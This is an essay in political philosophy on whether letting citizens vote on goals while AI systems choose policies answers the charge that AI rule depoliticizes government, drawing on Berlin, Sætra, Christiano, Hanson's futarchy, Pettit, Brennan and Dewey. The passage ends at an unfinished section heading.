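# Citizens Choose the Ends, Machines Choose the Means: Does This Answer the Depoliticization Charge?

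## The depoliticization charge and the ends–means reply

The depoliticization charge is the objection that letting artificial intelligence (AI) make public decisions treats questions on which citizens disagree as technical, and so removes them from public dispute. The standard answer, the ends–means reply, is that citizens would still choose the goals democratically and AI would choose only how to reach them. Both the charge and the reply depend on an idea from the opening of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture on freedom.

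Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (reprinted 1969) that political theory depends on disagreement about the ends of life. Where people agree on ends, he wrote, the only questions left concern means, and those are technical and "capable of being settled by experts or machines", like arguments between engineers or doctors. He thought this would hold even for the constitution and laws of a society of saintly anarchists with no conflict over ultimate purposes. He was describing what such an arrangement would require, not recommending it. Anyone who hopes to turn all moral and political problems into technological ones, he argued, must be counting on some enormous event, such as the final triumph of reason or a proletarian revolution, to end the disagreement first. He read the early French socialist Saint-Simon's slogan about replacing the government of persons with "the administration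 of things" in the same way.

Berlin's remark is that if people agree on ends, the remaining questions are technical. Critics of AI rule infer that a government that treats a question as technical is acting as though people agreed on the ends, which mostly they do not. This inference needs the further premise that questions are technical only where people agree on ends, which Berlin does not state but plainly assumes in his argument. Defenders of AI rule infer that once a vote settles the ends, the rest is work for experts or machines. Both sides accept Berlin's sentence but disagree about whether a vote counts as agreement. A vote produces a decision, which 49 percent of the voters may go on rejecting. Those voters may also care a good deal about which means the winners pick, since some means will be worse for them than others.

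Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 percent in Britain, 40 percent in the United States and over 75 percent in China.

### Three versions of the charge

People who say that AI depoliticizes government can mean rather different things, and an answer that works against one complaint may leave another untouched.

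Critics who make the depoliticization charge may mean that AI rule assumes agreement that does not exist. Engineers give a system an objective, such as the fewest road deaths, as if everyone in the city wanted that above all else. Some residents do, but others would accept a few more deaths for shorter journeys or lower taxes. If this is the complaint, the obvious remedy is to ask people what they want.

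A different complaint is that value choices are hidden, which can happen even when nobody pretends that citizens agree. The choices are built into numbers and definitions that few people ever see, and the public gets a plan labeled "optimal". Asking people what they want does not solve this, because officials or engineers still have to turn the answer into numbers. Publishing the numbers and definitions might.

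The last complaint is that citizens lose occasions to object. Even if the city publishes every number for anyone to read, citizens can do nothing about the value choices they see unless there is a hearing, council debate or election at which an objection could change the plan. (Conversely, a city can hold a well-attended hearing on a plan whose underlying numbers nobody in the room has seen.) Lechterman's criticism of "data democracy" is a version of this complaint. In that proposal, which Lechterman takes from the writer Jamie Susskind, a central system infers what citizens want from their travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, and politicians or a computer act on the result. Lechterman's most basic objection is that this neglects deliberation. Many democratic theorists think people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public, whereas data democracy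 assumes people have their preferences before any politics takes place.

That objection applies less to the ends–means reply than to data democracy, because under the reply citizens argue about the goals before they vote. It still partly applies, because much public argument is about particular plans, and people often find out what they are willing to give up only when a plan would take it from them.

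### The reply

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) states the reply clearly while defending AI rule with a thought experiment about a "magical decision box". Sætra uses "technocracy" to mean a state in which experts in science and technology hold power but have no authority to set society's goals. Politicians or the people define the good society, and the technocrats, in this case computers, choose and carry out the policies that most effectively lead to it.

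This proposal is more modest than the "algocrat" Lechterman also imagines, a system that would follow its own judgments about justice and the common good and decide which of the citizens' preferences deserve consideration. A defender of the ends–means reply, who claims only that a machine confined to means would not depoliticize government, can agree that the algocrat would.

The ends–means reply answers the complaint about false agreement well, because it requires only that people accept the result of a vote as binding, not that they agree. Its answer to the complaint about hidden values is that the goals state the values openly. Its answer to the complaint about lost occasions is that citizens still vote on the goals, which is the occasion that matters. These last two answers work only if the goals contain all the value questions, which is hard to judge without an example.

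### A city votes on road deaths

In a hypothetical city, residents vote to "cut road deaths without hurting poorer commuters or overspending". The council gives the mandate to an AI system, which finds three workable plans.

| Option | Deaths avoided per year | Extra minutes per commute, poorest fifth | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 22 | 1 | 40 |
| C | 26 | 3 | 25 |

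An **end** is a state of affairs a policy is meant to bring about, in this case a city with fewer road deaths. A **means** is the policy or action chosen to bring about an end, so A, B and C are rival means. A avoids the most deaths and costs the least, but it is the worst for poorer commuters. B is the best for poorer commuters but the worst on deaths and cost. C falls between them in every column.

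The word "without" in the mandate sounds like a **side constraint**, a limit on what the city may do in pursuit of its goal, whatever the gain from crossing it. Taken literally, it rules out all three plans, because each adds at least a minute to poorer people's journeys. Presumably the voters did not mean that, but the ballot contained no figure for the added minutes or for "overspending". If the limit is two minutes, only B is permissible. If overspending also means anything above 30 million, B is ruled out too and the city has no permissible plan. If the budget cap stays and the first limit rises to four minutes, only C is permissible.

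Perhaps the voters meant something softer, that harm to poorer commuters should count heavily against a plan without ruling it out. Then the system needs a **weight**, a number saying how much of one good may be given up for a unit of another. Leave cost aside for simplicity, and suppose that sparing the poorest fifth one minute per commute is worth one avoided death a year. Each plan's score is its deaths avoided minus its extra minutes:

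- A: 30 − 6 = 24
- C: 26 − 3 = 23
- B: 22 − 1 = 21

Now suppose that the minute is worth three avoided deaths:

- A: 30 − 18 = 12
- C: 26 − 9 = 17
- B: 22 − 3 = 19

The order has reversed, though nothing about the roads has changed. (Trading deaths against minutes looks monstrous when written down. But the minute recurs on every commute of a fifth of the city, and any city that declines to spend its whole budget on road safety is making some trade of this kind.)

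A **specification** is the full statement of goals, measures, weights and constraints that a system needs before it can rank policies. Measures are easy to overlook because they are already built into a table by the time anyone sees it. In this table, "poorer commuters" means the poorest fifth, and "hurting" is measured in minutes of travel, which leaves out fares and fines. Serious injuries do not appear at all. Each choice is defensible, but none follows from the nine words the residents voted for.

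### What the reply needs

For the ends–means reply to succeed, people must be able to fix their ends before they examine the means. Sætra's defence follows this order: the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, and only then can day-to-day politics begin. In the city, though, residents voted before they saw the table. Some, on learning that avoiding 30 deaths would add six minutes to each journey for the poorest commuters, will say that this is not what they voted for. They may have had a settled view all along and lacked the facts, in which case a better-informed ballot would solve the problem. Or they may be working out what they want only now, with the plans in front of them, as the American philosopher John Dewey thought people generally do. The second possibility is much worse for the reply, since no ballot held beforehand could record a view that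 voters had yet to form.

The reply also works only if the means carry no disputed values of their own. Suppose plan A uses cameras that log every car's movements, and plan B rebuilds junctions. The table has no column for a resident's objection to the cameras. A defender can add one by treating privacy as a further goal. That seems a fair answer when the resident objects to a result, such as how much the city learns about its residents. It is less clear that it answers someone who thinks the city should not track people at all, whatever the results.

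Following the philosopher Næss, Sætra grants that technical issues are political too, and gives this as the reason why handing them to computers amounts to a technocracy. He thereby concedes that whoever settles the technical questions governs, at least in part. Næss's remedy, which Sætra reports, is to evaluate technical matters in light of our ultimate values. A defender could adopt this remedy, but only by adding to the goals whatever values turn out to be at stake in the means.

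Finally, the vote must be complete enough to rank the policies. It need not settle every question about roads and money, but every reasonable reading of it must put the same plan first. The nine words would probably have sufficed if one plan had been the best in all three columns of the table. No plan is, so they do not suffice, and asking voters for more numbers may not solve the problem. Berlin observed that when liberty clashes with another principle, one or the other must yield in practice, and "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated", let alone turned into general rules. If the same is true of safety and fairness on the roads, many voters have no weight in mind for a ballot to collect. Berlin added that people must still find a practical compromise. Under AI rule, the machine cannot rank the plans until somebody has written that compromise into the specification, and if the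 voters have not done it, an official or an engineer will.

### Albania's AI minister

The nearest thing to a real case is in Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the system was to assess each bid for a public contract independently, to make tenders "100% free of corruption". A month later, however, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella was still a smiling avatar giving simple answers on the government's online portal. The state's information agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Diella has no entry of its own in the Albanian Government's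 list of cabinet members, which states that the prime minister "assumes responsibility" for its establishment and functioning.

The government presented a new model of centralized procurement on 17 November 2026 (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). Rama said in his speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that Diella would supervise how officials draft technical requirements, calculate price ceilings, and examine and evaluate bids. Humans are still to make the decisions, and Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system.

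Ministers set the goals. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, lists them as automation, lower costs, more transparency and better public services. Albanians influence that list through the governments they elect, which gives them much less say than the vote on ends that the reply imagines. The list also leaves out some of what the government cares about. In his speech, Rama took pride in small and medium-sized firms winning 93 percent of Albania's public contracts, against 46 percent in the European Union, but the share going to small firms is not among Ibrahimaj's goals. If the finished system scores bids on price, and larger firms can bid lower, that share will fall without anyone having chosen to reduce it.

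## The case for letting citizens set aims and machines choose policies

The most careful versions of the ends–means reply were written without AI in mind. The philosopher Thomas Christiano wanted to explain how citizens who know little economics can still be in charge of a country that needs economists. The economist Robin Hanson wanted betting markets to choose laws. Christiano gives the job of choosing the means to legislators and experts, Hanson gives it to speculators, and Sætra gives it to a machine. Christiano's and Hanson's reasons for dividing the work, and the problems with doing so, therefore mostly carry over to AI.

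### Why citizens should choose the aims

Christiano set out the view in books of 1996 and 2008 and in a 2012 article, *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*. He starts from the premise that most voters lack the extensive knowledge of social science and the many particular facts needed to work out which policy will achieve an aim. He attributes this to a lack of time, not talent. According to Ivanković's *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015), his point is that every citizen already has a job, and understanding law and economics properly would be a second one.

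Christiano thinks people can come to understand their own values and interests well, and that disputes about values call for much less expertise than disputes about means. He would therefore have citizens choose society's aims and legislators devise the policies, with experts advising. As long as citizens choose the aims, he argues, they are "in the driver's seat".

In *Values-Only Voting?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that bias and partisanship distort people's moral judgments as much as their factual ones, and that many university students cannot grasp the basics of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. Brennan seems to ask too much of voters. A commuter can know how much six extra minutes a day matter to her without being able to pass an exam on theories of justice. But she may not know how much those minutes should matter compared with other people's safety,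 and Brennan has more of a point there.

Christiano's version is stronger than most because the aims citizens choose include "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values", that is, the things worth having for their own sake and how much each should count against the others. In the city that voted on road deaths, residents would decide how much weight to give poorer people's time, so engineers wouldn't have to guess.

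It is less clear how citizens would set these aims. In Christiano's account, as Ivanković describes it, parties and civil society groups assemble packages of aims, and citizens mostly choose between packages, as consumers do. Christiano expects a party that ignores its supporters' values to lose those supporters, which should keep the packages roughly in line with what people want. But ten tradeoffs with two positions each make 1,024 possible packages, more than the number of parties in any country. A voter who prefers one party's balance between safety and taxes and another's balance between safety and privacy has to give up one of them, and her vote does not record which.

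Experts also have some influence over the aims, because Christiano lets them filter out aims that conflict with scientific findings. This is harmless when a party promises something physically impossible, but less so if experts call an aim impossible when it is merely expensive.

Ivanković accepts for the sake of argument that citizens know their values, but asks whether they can express them reliably. People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. If "save 30 lives a year" wins a vote that "let 70 people die instead of 100" would lose, whoever words the ballot has partly chosen the aim. Ivanković would add specialists in how people make choices to Christiano's list of experts. Somebody has to word the ballot, so this may well be better than leaving the wording to chance, but it gives another group of experts a role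 in setting aims, which was supposed to be left to citizens.

### Keeping the experts answerable

Letting citizens choose aims would achieve little if experts could quietly pursue different ones. Christiano relies on several mechanisms to prevent this, most of which depend on experts watching each other.

Citizens, politicians and experts each deliberate at their own level. The experts work in universities, parties, interest groups and parts of the administration. They help make policy, monitor how it turns out and "broadcast their opinions" about it. Christiano wants civil society to be diverse enough that different social groups have their own experts and no single group dominates. If trade unions and employers both have economists, for instance, someone will probably soon notice a mistake that suits employers.

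Citizens still have to understand some of what the experts tell them. Christiano argues that they can do this through a chain of what he calls overlapping understanding. An economist can explain most of a policy to a policy analyst, who can explain much of that to a politician or a well-informed journalist, who can explain the main points to everyone else, so nobody in the chain has to understand everything. Christiano claims only that the chain lets citizens see "to some extent" whether policy is achieving the aims they chose.

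In *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, Prijić-Samaržija (2015) classes this as "reliability democracy". The case for it depends on whether such mechanisms tend to produce correct decisions, and less on whether citizens can follow each one. That standard is sensible, but meeting it requires evidence that the mechanisms work. An explanation loses something each time it is passed on, and the citizen who hears it last mostly has to trust the journalist.

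Christiano also gives citizens an "indirect role" in checking that policy is faithful to their aims, and Ivanković finds it unclear what this means. It might require agencies that track each policy, assess its results and publish the findings. Or it might only mean that citizens know which policies the government is pursuing and judge them by how things turn out. The second is much easier to provide, and Brennan's main objection applies most strongly to it.

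### Betting on policies

Hanson would replace much of this machinery with a market, in a system he calls "futarchy" and sums up as voting on values but betting on beliefs. In *Futarchy*, he blames much of the vast gap in wealth between countries on bad policies that informed people could have warned against. He would pay people for being right rather than put those informed people in charge, because they might rule for their own benefit and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

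Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, rests the proposal on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institutions for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. Futarchy would then work like this:

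1. Elected representatives define national welfare as a number and set up agencies to measure it after the fact. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Hanson suggests starting with future gross domestic product (GDP), counting later years for less. The legislature could add leisure, happiness and even artistic achievement later.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. Speculators trade assets that pay in proportion to measured welfare. They do so in two markets, one where trades stand only if the policy becomes law and one where trades stand only if it does not.
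4. If the price in the "adopted" market is clearly higher over a substantial period, the policy becomes law, and the exchange cancels every trade in the other market.
5. When the agencies publish the welfare figure, the remaining bets pay out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each asset pays one dollar per point of the welfare index. The asset trades at $104 in the "adopted" market and $101 in the other, so speculators expect the policy to add three points, and it passes. Years later the index stands at 97, and people who bought at $104 lose $7 per asset. Those who traded at $101 have already got their money back. Nobody learns what the index would have been without the policy.

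Hanson has decent evidence that markets forecast well. He reports that betting markets came closer than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. These bets settle within weeks or months, though, and none depends on what would have happened under a different policy. The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that prediction markets have a strong record but would not use them to run an entire government. In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, Hanson rightly replies that one could say the same of elected representatives, although they, unlike prediction markets, have actually run governments.

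Some organizations have begun to experiment with futarchy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports great interest in it among DAOs, organizations that run on blockchain software and make decisions by members' votes. It also warns that a few people may decide which values a market includes, even when members approve the market in a routine vote. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) complains that Polymarket, a prediction market that does not choose policies, decides which possible futures people can bet on, and that outsiders then see only a neutral-looking percentage. Both papers raise versions of the complaint about hidden values.

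### A road in the welfare measure

Cowen also doubts that values and beliefs can be separated as easily as Hanson's slogan suggests. This problem applies even to GDP, Hanson's first choice of measure. A legislature that defines welfare as GDP presumably does so because it believes that richer people lead better lives. That belief is about the world and quite possibly false past a certain income, but in futarchy nobody bets on it. Brennan similarly argues that voters cannot sensibly choose between protecting the environment and economic growth until they know roughly how much of one they would lose by pursuing the other. Knowing this takes the social science that Christiano says voters lack.

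Hanson admits that representatives could write a policy into the definition of welfare. If they wanted a certain road, they could add a term that is large if the government builds the road as specified and zero if it does not. Speculators would then have to agree that the road raises expected national welfare, even if it were useless. Hanson proposes a rule against rigged definitions, which courts would enforce as they now enforce the rule that tax laws may not single out a particular person too directly. He also relies on the public to find such terms scandalous. If these safeguards failed, he says, the country would at worst return to something like familiar democracy.

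A court could apply this rule easily enough to a named road, but it would have more trouble with a term for having a railway station within ten miles of every town, or for streets without cameras. Some citizens want those things because of what they lead to, and others simply want to live in a country that has them. The court would have to decide which was the real reason, and so draw the line that Cowen doubts anyone can draw. Hanson's fallback, familiar democracy, is tolerable, but it doesn't help defend the ends–means reply either, because it leaves politicians to choose the means.

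He also expects the definition to contain bugs, his term for the unintended results of oversimplifying what people value. His proposed fix is another market, in which speculators bet on welfare as the legislature will define it at a later date, such as a year from now. If prices in that market clearly show that speculators expect a policy to look bad by the later definition, the policy does not pass. The fix is ingenious, and with it he recognizes that people may learn what they meant only after someone proposes a policy they hate. But the veto works only if speculators foresee that the legislature will notice the problem and fix it in time.

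In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson also considers collecting weights by showing random citizens two packages of outcomes, asking which they prefer, and fitting a function to thousands of answers. Residents of the hypothetical city might choose between 30 avoided deaths with six extra minutes and 22 avoided deaths with one extra minute. With enough answers, the city could infer a weight without asking any voter to state one. This method goes further than Christiano's packages because it has citizens judge tradeoffs directly. However, Hanson leaves aside which quantities the packages should contain. A resident who objects to cameras will see them in a package only if somebody has decided to measure surveillance.

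His more conservative option is to let an elected legislature edit the welfare function as it now edits laws. In his 2000 draft of the futarchy paper, for example, Hanson suggests that representatives could placate groups powerful enough to overthrow the government by giving more weight to outcomes those groups favor. Political disputes would then continue over the weights, and citizens who wanted to follow them would have to learn what the weights mean.

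### The magical decision box

In Sætra's thought experiment, a society discovers a box of unknown origin. People give it goals, constraints and other inputs, and it returns decisions without involving experts or markets. Rigorous tests have shown that it makes much better policies for its given goals than human experts do, and so far nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

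Sætra argues that it should, and that sufficiently good AI would be similar enough for the same argument to apply. The argument has three premises:

1. People should evaluate policies by their society's fundamental moral values, which politics has to find first.
2. Society should carry out the policies that this evaluation ranks best.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

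Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough to satisfy the third premise, and said the paper could be considered null and void until some AI was. The defence is "shallow" because it holds only if it survives objections, and Sætra considers five of them.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied. | Few people take part in making policy now, and Aristotle, the usual source for this idea, also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. |
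| People will not see a government they take no part in as legitimate. | They would take part in deciding society's values, on equal terms. |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. | This would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assist. What matters is who answers for the decision. |
| Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. | Politicians cannot follow their economists' reasoning either, and people can judge both by results. |
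| Nobody is clearly responsible when a machine decides. | The law could hold the machine's producers responsible, or a human council could oversee it. |

Sætra goes further on participation than the table shows, claiming that AI rule could revive democracy. If human politics concerned only fundamental values, people would need to know less to understand it and join in. Everyone would be equally free to argue about society's direction, though all would be excluded from making policy. People can discuss how much equality matters without having read a tax code, but they also need a reason to turn up. A resident who would never attend a debate on safety and equality may well attend a meeting about closing her street.

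Sætra's own example of participation seems to support the resident. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped design the algorithm for a food donation transport service, and the service became more efficient and seemed fairer to them. They were shaping the rules of one service, which is much more concrete than choosing a society's fundamental values.

The bigger problem with the reply about results is that it depends on tests showing that the box serves its goals better than human experts do. Sætra openly assumes these results in the story, which is a fair way to isolate the political objections. Outside the story, somebody has to run the tests. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, but to tell whether a policy was the best one available, the testers would have to know how the others would have turned out. Christiano's chain of explanation doesn't help, because nobody understands the box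 and the chain begins with an economist who understands the policy.

Sætra would trust real AI less than the box. Real systems reflect the values of the people who build them, many of whom are trying to make a profit, and models trained on normal behavior went wrong when Covid-19 changed it. Sætra therefore requires ongoing supervision, backup arrangements that let humans step in, and democratic control over society's basic goals.

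### Is it so bad to take decisions away from politicians?

Defenders of AI rule might also answer that taking some decisions out of politics is good. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, argues that democracies need to do this, and concludes: "No democratization without depoliticization." He uses "depoliticizing" to mean reducing elected politicians' direct control over a decision, not treating it as purely technical, which is what the depoliticization charge objects to.

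His simplest example is drawing electoral boundaries. Politicians who draw them have a personal stake in the result, so many countries leave the job to independent commissions, and they leave interest rates to central banks for similar reasons. Criminal sentencing is more controversial. Pettit imagines a lenient system that works well overall. Sooner or later, somebody who received community service instead of prison will commit a horrific crime. A politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if these cost more and do nothing to reduce crime. Pettit proposes that parliament appoint a commission of experts and members of the public to set sentencing guidelines and judge any change by its total benefits and costs.

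Pettit accepts that this is undemocratic if democracy means carrying out the people's collective will, but he thinks democracy should instead make government follow the considerations that everyone in a society recognizes as relevant to public decisions. Elections help because candidates compete to find policies that those considerations support. But elections also let majorities and insiders introduce policies that serve only themselves, so citizens need ways to challenge particular decisions, through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and public consultations. Pettit compares citizens in this role to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can reject or amend them. Writers take care because they know this.

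Pettit's argument helps defend AI rule against the crudest form of the charge. It shows that taking a decision away from politicians can protect an end that citizens share, and an AI system does not have to worry about reelection. Yet his commissions have safeguards that the plain ends–means reply lacks. Parliament keeps ultimate control of them at arm's length, and citizens can object to the means. Under the plain reply, a resident who hated the AI system's plan for the city's roads could do nothing until the next vote on goals. Citizens also need to be able to examine the reasoning behind a decision to contest it properly. They can object to the results of Sætra's black box, but they would struggle to show that its reasoning was bad.

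Pettit also does not leave all the values to voters. His sentencing commission must weigh costs against benefits, and he grants that people mostly disagree about how much weight each consideration should get. He says the considerations they do share may then favor a procedure for settling the disagreement, such as a majority vote, an impartial committee or even a lottery. A defender of AI rule who borrows this argument can no longer say that citizens chose the ends and the machine chose only the means, because a committee may have chosen the weights.

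### The yacht and the Full Employment Party

Brennan's main objection is that citizens who cannot choose the means also cannot tell whether somebody else has chosen them well. He compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who cannot sail but names the destination and can fire the captain. The owner can at least see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or in Haiti. Brennan then imagines that voters elect a Full Employment Party whose only goal is to reduce unemployment as much as possible, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed them, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible circumstances. To find out which, voters would need to understand social science, and the work was divided because they don't.

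The comparison is a little unfair, since a storm can also force a good captain into Haiti. The difference is in how much a bad result reveals. Suppose a good captain misses Bermuda on 1 voyage in 100 and a bad captain on 40 in 100. An owner who began with no idea which kind he had hired, and who finds himself in Haiti, should now be about 98 percent sure that his captain is bad. Suppose that unemployment doubles in 10 of every 100 terms of office under good policies and in 20 of every 100 under bad ones. Voters who also began with no idea should then be only about 67 percent sure that they got bad policies. (All these numbers are invented, but a doubling of unemployment is surely weaker evidence than arriving in the wrong country.)

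If an AI system pursued slightly different goals from the ones citizens chose, and nobody could tell from the results, the citizens would have voted without controlling anything. Brennan adds that citizens who get used to letting others choose policies may become even worse at judging those policies.

Hanson and Sætra would both have people judge by results. Hanson wrote in BBC Focus (2009) that citizens can keep control of national ends if they can judge how well a policy worked after the government has carried it out. His 2007 paper describes a theory on which voters would not need to understand policy at all, if it were clear who was responsible for it and people voted for incumbents only when their own lives had gone better than expected. Hanson does not rely on this theory, because real voters do not vote very selfishly. It would not answer Brennan anyway, because voters would still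 need to know how well they should have expected things to go.

Results are more informative when there are many of them. An AI system that makes hundreds of decisions could publish a forecast for every option before each choice, and people could later compare its forecasts with what happened. This would show whether the system was regularly wrong about the plans it chose, but not whether it regularly underrated the plans it rejected, because nobody carries those out. A city can test both options by rebuilding junctions in some districts and installing cameras in others, and Hanson also suggests trying out unpopular proposals on a small scale first. But a country cannot easily test two exchange rates on different groups of citizens.

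Betting markets don't entirely avoid the problem, even though speculators do the judging and lose money when they judge badly. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson says that nobody needs to work out afterwards which policy caused what. A government only has to pick the option with the highest expected welfare, and market prices supply the expectations. But in futarchy the exchange cancels all bets about the effects of policies that weren't adopted. If voters in the Full Employment Party's country had used futarchy, they could look up what speculators had expected under the rejected policy, but they couldn't check whether the speculators were right.

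There is also a dispute about whether the prices measure a policy's effect at all. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose the bull would slightly reduce national welfare. If the proposal is more likely to pass when the economy is strong, welfare will tend to be high in the cases where it passes, so its price will be high even though the bull does harm. Hanson has known about such biases since 1999, and he calls the problem minor in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. It arises when information comes out after the market has set its prices but before the decision is made. One of his remedies is to let the decision-makers trade in the market too. The critic who proposed the bull example replies that Hanson's remedies do not work. If that is right, futarchy would still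 choose some bad policies even if speculators were excellent forecasters.

That leaves independent audit, the most promising reply. Nearly everyone on this side of the argument proposes a version of it. Christiano relies on rival experts who publish their criticisms, Pettit on auditors and statisticians whom politicians do not control, and Sætra on a council that oversees the machine. Hanson would have several agencies measure welfare separately and take the median, so that no single agency could fake the figure. Such arrangements should catch false statistics and crude failures, such as a Full Employment Party that never tried to create jobs.

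Brennan replies that voters would have to know which auditors to believe, and that if they were good at sorting through experts, we probably would not need Christiano's scheme. This goes too far, because choosing between two verdicts on a policy is easier than designing the policy. A patient who could never plan an operation can still get a second opinion, and she learns a good deal if two surgeons with no reason to agree tell her the same thing. But second opinions help most when experts agree, and economists can disagree for decades about what caused a recession. When they do, voters will probably believe whichever auditor they already liked.

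Defenders can also point out that voters already have the same trouble judging human governments. Sætra makes this point about transparency, and reports the philosopher John Danaher's reply that living with a problem now is no reason to accept a worse form of it.

Even an auditor whom everyone trusts needs a standard to audit against. In the city, she could confirm that plan A had turned out as the AI system forecast, but she could not tell a resident whether the city should have chosen plan B, because the ballot included no weights for comparing the plans.

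## Dewey's argument that ends are settled while choosing means

A better ballot could ask the city's residents for weights as well as goals, but John Dewey's work gives a reason to doubt that they would have weights to give. His view, the **ends–means continuum**, is that people judge ends and means together, and that each end is also a means to further consequences. If he was right, citizens often cannot finish choosing the ends before a machine starts choosing the means.

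Dewey (1859–1952) developed this view over several decades and set it out most fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

### The walker at the ditch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates the argument with an example from Dewey's *How We Think*, in which a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch.

1. Her end starts as a rough idea. She wants to get to the lake, and she could jump the ditch or build a bridge. Each possibility sends her looking for facts, such as how far she can jump and whether there is a log nearby. By the time she can describe her problem completely (she needs to drag this log to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk across), she has also solved it.
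2. The worth of the end depends on what it costs to reach. The only log that spans the ditch is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a fall would injure her seriously. The lake starts to look less attractive.
3. The worth of the end also depends on what follows from reaching it. There is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Crossing the ditch would bring her nearer to the lake, but also to the bear.
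4. Her inquiry into the means can therefore change her end. She began by wondering how to reach the lake, and she may finish by deciding to stay where she is.

Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before investigating what must be given up for it and what it leads to. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he warned that ends treated as final become "frozen and isolated", which makes people narrow and, in extreme cases, fanatical.

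Dewey called the idea that guides a person's choices an "end-in-view", to distinguish it from the outcome. His reply to the revolutionary Leon Trotsky (Dewey, reprinted 1964) compares it to someone's idea of a house, which helps in building the house but is not the finished house. A builder who discovers that the ground is soft will change the drawings. Dewey thought an end-in-view should rest on what people know about the means likely to produce it. He thought the maxim "the end justifies the means" had a bad name because people let an end they profess, perhaps sincerely, justify whatever they do for it.

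A defender of the ends–means reply can answer that the walker's ends never changed. She always cared more about avoiding injury than about an afternoon by the lake, and at the ditch she only learned that she might have to choose between them. On this view, she already ranked the complete outcomes, with reaching the lake unhurt first, going home unhurt second, and reaching the lake with a broken leg third. If citizens put their own rankings on the ballot, the machine can choose the means.

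This is probably right about the walker. But the defender also needs citizens to have rankings for questions like how many minutes of a stranger's commute are worth one avoided death, which most people have thought about much less than broken legs.

### The buyer of a suit

Dewey gave a harder example in "The Logic of Judgments of Practice", which Welchman dates to 1915 in *Logic and Judgments of Practice*. A man shopping for a suit cares about price, durability and style, and he has to judge how much cheapness matters in this purchase. If he had already decided that only cheapness mattered, he would take the cheapest suit and have nothing to judge. If he discovers that the cheapest suit is badly made, its low price counts for less with him.

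One objection is that the man had already decided how much each quality matters before he entered the shop, so he only has to add up the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dewey's answer by supposing that the man normally puts durability and cheapness ahead of style, but needs this suit for interviews that could lead to a much better paid job. He might decide that style matters more than usual because he has to make a good impression. He might reason that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only until he gets the job. Or he might expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and buy a suit that he will still like then.

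Some of this is ordinary calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain suit costs $200 and lasts ten years, while an elegant one costs $500 and lasts four. By his usual standard of cost per year, the plain suit is much better, at $20 against $125. Now suppose the new job pays $20,000 more a year and the elegant suit raises his chance of getting it by two percentage points. That is worth $400 in the first year, more than the $300 difference in price, so he should buy the elegant suit. A machine that knew he wanted the money could have worked this out. He now weighs the qualities of suits differently, but he is still pursuing the same end.

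The defender has more trouble with the man who expects his tastes to change. A machine choosing his suit would need instructions on whether to serve his present tastes or the ones he will have in the job. He cannot report his future tastes, and he cannot work out from his present ones how far to defer to them. He has to decide what sort of dresser to become. This hardly matters with a suit, but cities face the same problem on a larger scale. Whether a city builds for cars or for bicycles now will affect how many of its residents want parking in twenty years.

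Dewey accepted that a buyer may arrive with a model suit in mind, but he thought most people would adjust the model once they saw what the shop had. He wrote that someone who could not adjust in this way on moral questions would have stopped being a moral agent and become "a reacting machine".

A person may also not discover that two of his ends conflict until he has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* quotes an example from a textbook by Dewey and Tufts. A citizen is loyal and grateful to his country but believes that a war it has entered is wrong. Until then, his loyalty and his religious convictions had supported each other. If a pollster had asked him a year earlier, he would have sincerely endorsed both, but he could not have said how much each should count against the other, because he had never needed to know.

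### What Dewey leaves fixed

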